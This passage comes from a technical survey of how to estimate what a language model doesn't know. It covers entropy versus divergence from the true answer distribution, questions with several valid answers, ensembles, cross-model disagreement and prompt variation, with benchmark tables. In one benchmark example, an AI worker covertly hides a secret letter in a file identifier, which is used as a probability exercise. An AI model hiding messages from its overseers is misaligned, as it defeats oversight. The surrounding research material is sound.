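Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this limit. If the entropy is at least δ, no answer can have a probability above some maximum α. That includes the correct answer, so the divergence is at least −log α. For K possible answers, α is the solution of

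−α log α − (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(K − 1)] = δ

The left side is the highest entropy possible when one answer has probability α, reached when the other answers split the rest equally. The guarantee gets weaker as K grows, because small probabilities on many answers can add up to a lot of entropy. At an entropy of 0.5 nats, α is 0.80 for two possible answers and 0.93 for fifty, and the minimum divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.07.

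Low entropy can't guarantee a small divergence, because the model may be confident in a false answer. A second theorem shows that such errors must be rare if the model's average loss is small. If the entropy is at most δ, and δ is no more than ln 2, the most likely answer has at least some probability γ. When that answer is false, the correct one has a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the loss on that question is at least −log(1 − γ). A small average leaves room for only a few losses that large. Let L be the average loss over all questions, and s the share of questions with an entropy of at most δ. Among those low-entropy questions,

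share with a divergence of at most −log γ ≥ 1 − L / [s × (−log(1 − γ))]

For δ = 0.5, γ is again 0.80, regardless of the number of possible answers. Suppose 80% of the questions have an entropy below 0.5. If the average loss is 0.2, at least 84% of those questions have a divergence of 0.22 or less. If the average loss is 1.0, the theorem guarantees this for only 22% of them. An experimenter can measure the average loss only on questions with known answers, so the guarantee does not extend to a new kind of question.

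### When there are several valid answers

The divergence has a lower limit because p* puts all its probability on one answer. The table shows the two-answer case when both answers are equally valid, so p* is (0.50, 0.50).

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | KL if only the first is correct | KL if only the second is correct | KL if both are equally valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
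| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.223 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.614 |

In the last column, the model with the highest entropy matches the truth exactly, and the divergence grows as the entropy falls. Someone who knew that p* was uniform could still use entropy, but would have to take high entropy as the sign that the model is close to the truth. But as Tomov and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance how the true probability divides among the answers.

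A better formula can't solve this problem. Take any distribution p over K answers, and consider two possible truths:

- p* equals p, so the divergence is zero.
- p* puts all its probability on the answer that p considers least likely. The smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K.

The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from p alone has the same value in both and cannot be used to determine the divergence. If the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the divergence could be anything from 0 to 1.61. The proof applies to semantic entropy, to the probability of the top answer, and to any combination of them.

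### A test on questions with several answers

To test the link, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true distributions. They took questions from two collections, AmbigQA and *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), and reworded each to ask for one answer, such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They then split English Wikipedia into about 65 million short passages and searched for those containing both a keyword from the question and a valid answer. A language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. Elsa had 188 such passages and Anna 91, so the estimated true probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33.

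The resulting collections, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. The average entropy of the true distributions is 1.11 nats in MAQA\* and 0.64 in AmbigQA\*.

For each question, the researchers drew 30 answers from a model, grouped them by meaning, and computed the divergence from the estimated truth. They gave any valid answer missing from the samples a probability of 0.01. This choice affects the divergence, because a missing answer with a true probability of one third adds 1.17 nats to it.

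The concordance score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy had these scores:

| Model | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
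| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Semantic entropy was close to guessing on MAQA\* and somewhat better on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the many AmbigQA\* questions whose true distribution has almost no entropy. On MAQA\*, iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several valid answers, scored 0.53 to 0.60, and probes trained to predict the divergence from the model's hidden states scored 0.56 to 0.65. The scores fell as H(p*) rose, and many dropped below 0.5 on the most ambiguous questions. The reversal in the two-answer table therefore also occurs in real models.

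The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often has not learned any valid answer and its outputs vary widely, so its entropy still reflects missing knowledge. A larger model has learned the answers, and more of its remaining entropy comes from the question's ambiguity.

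Yang and colleagues had found more favourable results with the original MAQA questions, where entropy and the consistency of repeated answers remained useful when questions had several answers. On world-knowledge questions, the AUROC of entropy for Mistral 7B was 0.69 with either one answer or several, while for Qwen1.5 7B it fell from 0.72 with one answer to 0.64 with several. But they asked the models to list every answer and measured the entropy at the first token of each one. Such a request has only one correct response, apart from the order of the items, so it removes much of the ambiguity that Tomov and colleagues wanted to study.

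### Is text frequency the right truth?

The proofs hold for any p*, but the concordance scores depend on the assumption that the true probability of an answer is its share of the relevant statements in Wikipedia. Tomov and colleagues support this assumption with other studies, which found that models' probabilities on factual questions correlate with how often facts appear in training text, and with their own data, in which the divergence was smaller for facts that appeared more often. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited data would approach these frequencies.

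They also checked how much the results depend on the counts. They repeated the counting with two large collections of training text, RedPajama and The Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting distributions was only 0.05 to 0.10. For Gemma 3 12B on MAQA\*, the concordance of semantic entropy was 0.55 with both Wikipedia and RedPajama, and 0.53 with The Pile. In another check, they treated the counts as a small sample from an unknown distribution and averaged over the possible distributions, which lowered the concordance to as low as 0.50.

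These checks show that the counts are fairly stable, but they don't show that frequency is the right standard. An encyclopedia may mention Elsa twice as often as Anna, but that doesn't make it a mistake to answer "Elsa" every time. The divergence can be split to show how much depends on this assumption. If V is the set of valid answers and p(V) their total probability under the model, then

KL(p*‖p) = −log p(V) + KL(p*‖p within V)

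where "p within V" means the model's probabilities for the valid answers, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term measures how much probability the model gives to false answers, and does not depend on text frequency at all. The second measures how far the model's division among valid answers differs from the frequencies.

Suppose one model gives Elsa 0.99 and Anna 0.01. Another gives Elsa 0.40, Anna 0.20 and Moana, who is in a different film, 0.40.

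| Model | Entropy | −log p(V) | KL within V | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always Elsa | 0.056 | 0 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| Often Moana | 1.055 | 0.511 | 0.000 | 0.511 |

The model that is always right has the larger total divergence. Entropy ranks the two models correctly if the goal is to avoid false answers, but incorrectly if the goal is to match the frequencies. The scores on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* are therefore good evidence that entropy does not track the full divergence, but weaker evidence about whether it can detect false answers.

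### What calibration adds

Calibration provides a different link between entropy and the truth. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, derive it for the next token, but the argument also works for whole answers. A model is fully calibrated if, among all the questions to which it gives a particular distribution p, the answers occur in exactly those proportions. Its average loss on those questions is then Σ p log(1/p), which is H(p). Averaging over all questions and splitting the loss as before gives

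average H(p) = average loss = average H(p*) + average KL(p*‖p)

The average entropy of a calibrated model therefore contains both kinds of uncertainty. The earlier model that gives English 0.80, French 0.10 and Hindi 0.10 for every film is calibrated, with an entropy of 0.64 nats. Each film has one original language, so H(p*) is zero and all 0.64 nats are divergence. Suppose instead that the question were about the language of a random line from the film, and that every film mixed the three languages in those proportions. The same model would then have the same entropy but zero divergence.

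The identity also implies that a calibrated model's average divergence is at most its average entropy, because H(p*) cannot be negative. This holds even if the questions have several valid answers, and it holds separately for each group of questions that receive the same distribution. Low entropy therefore means that a calibrated model is close to the truth on average, while high entropy could still mean either ignorance or several valid answers. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns a single question, for which any p* is possible. Calibration constrains only the average of the true distributions over many questions.

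Low entropy is not a sign that the model is close to the truth if the model is not calibrated. Suppose the film model becomes overconfident and gives English 0.98 and the other two languages 0.01 each. Its entropy falls to 0.11, but its average loss rises to 0.94. The divergence then also includes a calibration error, which is the divergence of the true proportions from the predicted ones.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well calibrated language models are by adjusting the models' probabilities and measuring the improvement. For 45 versions of publicly available models, the adjustment reduced the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. These were base models, trained only to continue text, so the result does not show that a chatbot's answers are calibrated. In Tomov and colleagues' experiment, the entropy of the instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even those with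 several valid answers, and their average divergence was much larger than the base models'. Low entropy in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its distribution matches the true one.

#### A benchmark with exact probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating p* by using invented cases from three simulations, about peer review, covert messages and company defaults. Each simulation draws a set of hidden facts, determines the outcome from them, and produces a short memo that reveals only some of them. The true probability of the outcome is the total probability of all the sets of facts that fit both the memo and the outcome, divided by the total probability of all the sets that fit the memo.

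The simulation of covert messages shows how a calibrated predictor can be far from the truth. An AI worker generates a 16-letter file identifier. Half the time, it hides a secret letter at a fixed position, and otherwise all the letters are random. In the easiest version, the memo reveals the secret letter. If the letter at that position doesn't match, the worker didn't hide it. If it does match, the probability that the worker hid it is 26/27, because a random letter matches one time in 26. Averaged over all memos, the entropy of the true distribution is 0.082. A predictor that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and has an entropy of 0.693. Its average divergence from the true distribution is 0.611, the difference between the two entropies.

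In the benchmark, each of 16 models read 25 memos with their outcomes and then stated probabilities for new cases. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest for the other two simulations. In the peer-review simulation, going from zero to fifty examples lowered the divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model specialised in decisions, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Dai and colleagues used the exact probabilities to rank models. They did not test whether entropy can substitute for the divergence, but their data would allow that test without any assumption about text frequency. However, the simulations measure how well a model learns from examples, not whether it remembers facts.

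### Missing knowledge, several answers and unclear questions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests the same problem without needing a true distribution. It presents 539 sets of three related questions, derived from MAQA and checked by people. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another asks for any one of several correct answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?", so a good reply would ask what the user means. Any valid answer counts as correct, however often it appears in text.

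The study applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. It scored them with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding at random scores 0, and a perfect ordering scores 1. The averages for three of the measures were:

| Measure | One correct answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three types |
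|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse when questions had several valid answers or when some of the questions were unclear. But 4 of the measures for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 for Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better with several valid answers than with one. The study tested fewer measures on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and those generally did worse too.

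Semantic entropy kept much of its ability to detect false answers in this study, whereas its concordance with the divergence on MAQA\* was close to chance. The two scores are on different scales, but this contrast is what one would expect if much of the divergence on MAQA\* came from how models divide their probability among valid answers.

The two complications distort entropy in opposite directions. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, its entropy and the surprisal of each answer are both log N, so correct answers look uncertain. When a question was unclear, the models rarely asked for clarification. They usually settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their uncertainty was lower than for false answers to clear questions. No single entropy threshold can correct both errors, because the first requires a higher threshold and the second a lower one.

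### Classifying or clarifying the question first

Since the model's own distribution can't reveal how many answers are valid, researchers have tried to get that information from elsewhere.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, first estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. They train one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then average the two predictions, weighted by that probability. A variant uses one predictor and adjusts its score for ambiguity. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has might say 256 (the total) or 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. Adjusting for ambiguity brought the estimate close to zero.

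The classifier itself is not very accurate. Its AUROC for recognising ambiguous questions was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. It gave the Pac-Man question a probability of 0.53 of being ambiguous, and an unambiguous question about the number of lines in a sonnet 0.44. Even so, averaging the two predictors improved error detection for Qwen3-14B. The prediction rejection ratios were:

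| Questions and measure | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With true ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six measures combined | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, six measures combined | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Semantic entropy gained more from the classifier's guesses than from the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The guesses may also contain information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity, since the features used to recognise ambiguity include the number of answer groups and the network's hidden states. That would also explain why the gain nearly disappears when the error predictor already has all six measures. The gain from the true labels, 0.05 on AmbigQA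 and 0.03 on TriviaQA, is probably a better estimate of what knowing about ambiguity adds to semantic entropy. The method also needs labelled ambiguous questions for training. The researchers chose its settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, so the results may look better than they are.

Unclear questions allow a more direct approach, which is to work out what the user might mean. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, split the total entropy into three parts:

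total entropy = specification uncertainty + remaining aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

Specification uncertainty is the amount by which the entropy should fall once the user clarifies the question. If "Who won the race?" could equally well refer to two races, and the model is certain of a different winner for each, the total entropy is 0.693 and all of it is specification uncertainty. To estimate this part, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each question and compared the models' answers across the clarifications. They estimated the epistemic part from disagreement among several models.

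Specification uncertainty was the best of the three parts at detecting unclear questions. On AmbigQA, its AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.67 for three groups of models, compared with about 0.50 for ordinary entropy without clarifications. The advantage was smaller on questions about a passage from which the researchers had removed the key information. There, specification uncertainty scored 0.77 to 0.79 and ordinary entropy scored 0.73 to 0.78.

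Separating the parts did not make false answers easier to detect. On clear AmbigQA questions, the remaining aleatoric part had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72 for the three groups, compared with 0.84, 0.84 and 0.77 for ordinary entropy. This test included only clear questions, which have little specification uncertainty to remove, so the method might still help on unclear ones.

Clarification cannot help when a question is already clear and has several valid answers. A request to name one princess in *Frozen* is clear, so clarifying it leaves a model's entropy unchanged, whether the model is choosing between Elsa and Anna, who are both correct, or between Elsa and Moana, who is from another film. Vashurin and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating all the entropy left after clarification as missing knowledge. This assumption is correct only if each clarified question has a single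 answer.

Both remedies therefore restore only part of the link between entropy and the truth. If we know that a question is ambiguous, we know that its entropy is less reliable, but not which answers are valid or how likely each should be. An experimenter who can choose the questions can more simply add a detail that leaves only one correct answer. *Why Don't You Know?* made its single-answer questions this way from questions with several answers. Semantic entropy had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on the originals.

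## Estimating divergence without knowing the true answer

The divergence from the true distribution p* is the most direct measure of what a model doesn't know, but p* is rarely available. Tomov and colleagues had to search 65 million Wikipedia passages to estimate p* for about 3,000 questions. For a new question, experimenters need to substitute another distribution r and compute KL(r‖p) or a similar score instead of KL(p*‖p). Researchers have taken r from a larger model, from other models of similar size, from several versions of one model, and from the same model under a different prompt.

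### Two confident models

Suppose two models answer the question about Australia's capital. Each gives 0.98 to one city and 0.01 to each of the other two.

| Model A's answer | Model B's answer | Entropy of each | Jensen–Shannon divergence | A's KL from truth | B's KL from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 0.112 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 0.112 | 0.630 | 0.020 | 4.605 |
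| Sydney | Sydney | 0.112 | 0 | 4.605 | 4.605 |

Entropy is the same in every row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is high when the models disagree, so it can expose a confident error that entropy misses. It doesn't show which model is wrong, and it is zero when both models answer Sydney, just as it is when both are right. Every substitute below can fail in this way if the reference shares the model's error.

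### A larger model

Larger models predict text better, so their distributions should be closer to the true one. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) uses this to classify a small model's uncertainty. A small model may be unsure how to continue both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". A larger model will probably be confident that "Sweden" follows the first but still uncertain about the second, which has many natural continuations.

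The researchers ran both models over text from outside their training data, such as Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff. They selected tokens where the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, for example 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was in the same band. They left out tokens where the large model's entropy fell between zero and the band.

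These labels depend only on the large model's entropy, so they are a rough guide to the divergence. When the large model is certain of a token, KL(large‖small) is the surprisal of that token under the small model. When both models are uncertain, the label is always aleatoric, even if they favour completely different tokens and the divergence is large.

To avoid running the large model on every new prompt, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the small model's hidden states. They trained it on Wikipedia and also tested it on other kinds of text. The AUROCs were:

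| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

A threshold on the small model's own entropy scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia, because the narrow band removes most of the information in that entropy. The researchers also balanced the preceding tokens between the two classes, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that uncertainty is high after a full stop. The probe's scores are therefore good evidence that a small model's hidden states contain information about which gaps in its knowledge a larger model could fill.

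The test was easier than real use would be. When the researchers removed the artificial gap between the classes and divided them at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%. If the large model also lacks a fact, the small model's ignorance is mislabeled as aleatoric. The test also includes only tokens about which the small model is uncertain, so it excludes confident errors.

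### Other models of similar size

A larger model may not exist, or may be too expensive to run. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, instead compare a model with others of about its own size. Their method needs only the text of the answers. It samples answers from every model, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the cosine similarity between these lists to compare answers. The scores are:

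self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the model

cross-model disagreement = 1 − average similarity between one of its answers and an answer from another model

epistemic score = cross-model disagreement − self-disagreement

Self-disagreement represents the aleatoric part. Adding it to the epistemic score gives the total uncertainty, which is simply the cross-model disagreement.

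Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 if they name different cities. Each model in the table above then has a self-disagreement of 0.039. If both models favour the same city, their cross-model disagreement is also 0.039 and the epistemic score is zero. If they favour different cities, the cross-model disagreement is 0.980 and the epistemic score is 0.941.

Unlike KL divergence, the epistemic score can be zero for two different distributions. If one model answers Canberra or Sydney with equal probability and the other always answers Canberra, the first model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with the second model are both 0.5, so the score is zero. If the first model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 instead, the score is −0.08. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that a score of zero implies matching distributions only under extra conditions,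 including that both models are equally self-consistent.

#### Results with equal numbers of answers

The main experiment used five chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Ten tasks covered question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation, with 100 prompts each. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers computed self-disagreement from ten answers by one model and the other scores from two answers by each of the five. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. The average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers included:

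| Task | Self-disagreement | Epistemic score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (several reasoning steps) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Total cross-model disagreement detected errors better than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The epistemic score, which subtracts self-disagreement from that total, did worse than self-disagreement on seven of them, so the subtraction usually makes errors harder to detect. The total is the better choice for someone who only wants to find wrong answers.

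Some of the largest gains are uncertain. On CoQA and translation, the models were right 91–97% of the time, so each model's AUROC depends on only three to nine errors. The evidence from TriviaQA is stronger. In a separate comparison on that dataset, one answer from each of five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, while twenty answers from a single model gave 0.71 to 0.84. More samples from one model can't reveal an error that it always repeats. Llama's total score with ten answers is 0.87 in this comparison but 0.78 in the main results, despite the same set-up. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the scores from this comparison are best compared only with each other.

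The epistemic score was most useful where self-disagreement was low. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic scores than correct ones. The method also raised the AUROC for larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Generating the answers with five models takes as much computation as sampling ten answers from one model, but loading five models takes extra time. On a single graphics processor, the five models took 392 seconds and the single model took 244. On five processors in parallel, the five models took about 78 seconds.

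#### Shared errors and different strengths

Models trained on similar data may have learned the same false statements. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between the models then underestimates how much they don't know. The questions in TruthfulQA are about misconceptions common in human writing, and the total score gained only 0.02 there. The paper attributes the small gain to the variety of valid answers, but misconceptions shared by all five models would have the same effect.

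The method can also give a model's correct answer a high epistemic score when the other models are wrong. On arithmetic problems, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, but its epistemic score had an AUROC of only 0.35, so the score was usually higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones. Across tasks, the epistemic score worked better when the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). A similar problem arises when a question has several valid answers, because two models can disagree without either being wrong.

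The choice of similarity measure also matters, because two cities can be close in meaning even when only one is the correct answer. On TriviaQA, measuring similarity with a model that checks for entailment raised the total score's AUROC for all five models, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Mistral.

### Several versions of one model

If researchers train the same kind of network several times, with different random starting points and orders of training text, the resulting versions should agree on what can be clearly learned from the data and disagree elsewhere. Researchers usually measure this disagreement with the mutual information between the answer and the choice of version, which equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the versions' predicted distributions.

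#### How much an ensemble can reveal

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what share of the missing knowledge such an ensemble reveals. They pool the versions' predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The pooled prediction always has a loss no higher than the versions' average loss, and the difference between the two is called the spread:

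average KL from the truth = spread + KL of the pooled prediction from the truth

The spread measures the part of the missing knowledge that we can compute from the ensemble's predictions alone, which are not enough to determine the remaining KL divergence.

In the row of the table where one model favours Canberra and the other Sydney, the average KL from the truth is 2.313. The pooled prediction gives each city 0.476, so its KL is −ln 0.476 = 0.742, leaving a spread of 1.570, or 68% of the average KL. If both models favour Sydney, the average KL rises to 4.605 but the spread is zero, so none of the divergence can be detected from the ensemble.

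In real ensembles, the visible share of the error is much smaller than 68%. For independently trained versions of public models with 7 million to 9.7 billion parameters, it was between about 5% and 15% when predicting recent web text. These figures are corrected for the small number of versions, but they also depend on the entropy of the text, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the lowest loss among the models they tested as their estimate. The true entropy is probably lower, which would make the visible shares smaller.

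The visible share grows with model size because the invisible part shrinks faster than the spread. In the public models, each doubling in size reduces the invisible part by about 15–20% and the spread by about 8–13%. Extrapolating these trends to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 17–33%, or 10–42% with the uncertainty about the entropy of text included. No ensemble that large was available to test this, and the trend reverses if the entropy of text is assumed to be much lower. These results are for all kinds of tokens, so the share for factual answers could differ.

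Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether the spread could predict the divergence at individual tokens, using a larger model's distribution in place of the true one. They compared the spread with a single model's entropy and with a probe based on Ahdritz and colleagues' method. The table gives R² for the largest ensemble in each public family. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average divergence scores 0.

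| Model family | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

The spread did best in all four families, but entropy did better than the spread in a set of much smaller models that the researchers trained themselves. The probe's poor results don't contradict Ahdritz and colleagues, because the probe had only 1,152 training examples and had to predict the exact divergence instead of choosing between two well-separated classes.

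#### Cheaper ensembles

Training several large models from scratch is usually too expensive. One alternative is to train a single model most of the way and then continue from it several times with the remaining text in different orders. In their own small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this reduces the spread according to

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

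Models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread, and models that separate 90% of the way through lose about 82%. LoRA, another common method, freezes the shared model and trains only a small set of added weights, which reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Low disagreement in an ensemble built in these ways to save compute may therefore reflect how its members were trained rather than what they know.

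Hamidieh and colleagues' results also suggest this. When they replaced the other models with noisy copies of the model being tested, the gain over self-disagreement was smaller overall.

#### Small drafts in place of an ensemble

Some systems already run small models beside a large one to save time: the small "draft" models propose the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several such drafts to estimate the large model's uncertainty. If the drafts' distributions are q₁ to q_K, their mixture is q_mix and the reference is p_T, then

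average KL(q_k‖p_T) = JSD(q₁, …, q_K) + KL(q_mix‖p_T)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the drafts, and the last term measures how far their mixture is from the reference, p_T. Suppose p_T is the firm distribution from earlier, one draft has the same distribution, and the other has the loose one. The average KL is then 0.375, of which 0.148 is disagreement between the drafts and 0.227 is the distance of their mixture from p_T.

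In theory, p_T is the average prediction of many plausible versions of the large model. Park and colleagues approximated these versions by adding noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and trained another model to imitate their average. They then trained six drafts, each with 3 billion parameters, on text that the large model had generated for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. They used a separate part of this text for each draft to keep the drafts different.

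Training the drafts brought the estimates closer to the mutual information among the noisy versions. The root-mean-square error fell from 0.327 with untrained drafts to 0.204 with trained ones, and the rank correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Training didn't improve the detection of wrong answers, though. The AUROC was 0.785 with untrained drafts and 0.784 with trained ones, while a method that runs three noisy copies of the large model scored 0.782. Training did make the estimated probabilities of error slightly better calibrated.

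Six drafts with 3 billion parameters each need 0.75 times as much computation as three passes of the large model. Adding one pass of the large model raises the total to 1.08, so the drafts save computation only if the system would run them anyway. Drafts with 1 billion parameters each lower the total to 0.58, with an AUROC of 0.778.

The estimate is also likely to miss the model's confident errors, because noisy copies of one model tend to repeat them. If the large model always answers Sydney and the drafts have learned to imitate it, both terms in the formula are close to zero. The results come only from arithmetic problems, so they don't show how well the method would find missing facts.

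### The same model under changed prompts

Experimenters who have only one model can vary the prompt and see how the answers change. The earlier proof showed that no score computed from the model's distribution for a single prompt can determine the divergence. It doesn't apply here, because using several prompts provides more information than that one distribution. But a new prompt can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

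#### Asking again with an earlier answer

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which means giving a model the same question repeatedly and including its earlier answers in the prompt. If the model's probabilities for the answers are correct, its earlier answers shouldn't affect the next one. Dependence between the answers is therefore a sign of missing knowledge.

To see why, let Q be the model's joint distribution over a first answer A and a second answer B. The true distribution for the pair is p* × p*, since the first answer has no effect on which answers are valid. The divergence between them is

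KL(Q‖p* × p*) = I(A; B) + KL(Q_A‖p*) + KL(Q_B‖p*)

where Q_A and Q_B are the separate distributions of the two answers. KL divergence is never negative, so the mutual information I(A; B) is a lower bound on the total, and computing it doesn't require p*. The bound applies to the pair of answers and uses KL(model‖truth), the reverse of the direction in the model's loss.

Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney even odds, then repeats whichever city is in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, so the model's distribution must be wrong. If the model also gives Elsa and Anna even odds as princesses in *Frozen*, but its second answer doesn't depend on the first, the mutual information is zero. The entropy of a single answer is 0.693 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

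A lower bound of zero doesn't show that the model is right. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is wrong, but there is no mutual information between its answers. The bound can also be positive when a model knows two correct names but gives Anna because the prompt already contains Elsa, since its answers then depend on each other.

The later evidence is mostly negative. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the original gains were mainly on questions with several answers, with little benefit on single-answer questions. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, iterative prompting did little better than guessing even on questions with several answers.

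#### Repeating the prompt with a candidate token

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no training or correct answers. It resembles Pezeshkpour's explicit instillation, but puts the model's own guesses in the prompt instead of a known fact. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, they build a prompt from the original text followed by that token, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again. They then compute the entropy of the next token for each prompt and use the lowest value as the score.

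A model that lacks a fact should copy the candidate, which lowers its entropy. If the text has many valid continuations, one example should have less effect. To show that this behaviour is possible, the researchers first trained a small network on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with answers redrawn at random each time. The network copied a supplied answer only for questions with fixed answers.

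On real text, the test was much weaker than the probe. With labels from a larger LLaMA model, the test's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. With Pythia models, it was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than the original entropy. Removing the separator lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56 in one comparison with LLaMA. The test would probably work badly on recent chatbots that accept almost any statement in the prompt, because they might copy the candidate whether or not they knew the answer.

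#### Distance from an ideally prompted model

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model with the best possible prompt as the reference, where the best prompt is the one that brings the model's predictions closest to the true distribution, on average over all inputs. There are far too many possible prompts to find this one by search, but the paper derives a bound from its effect on the network.

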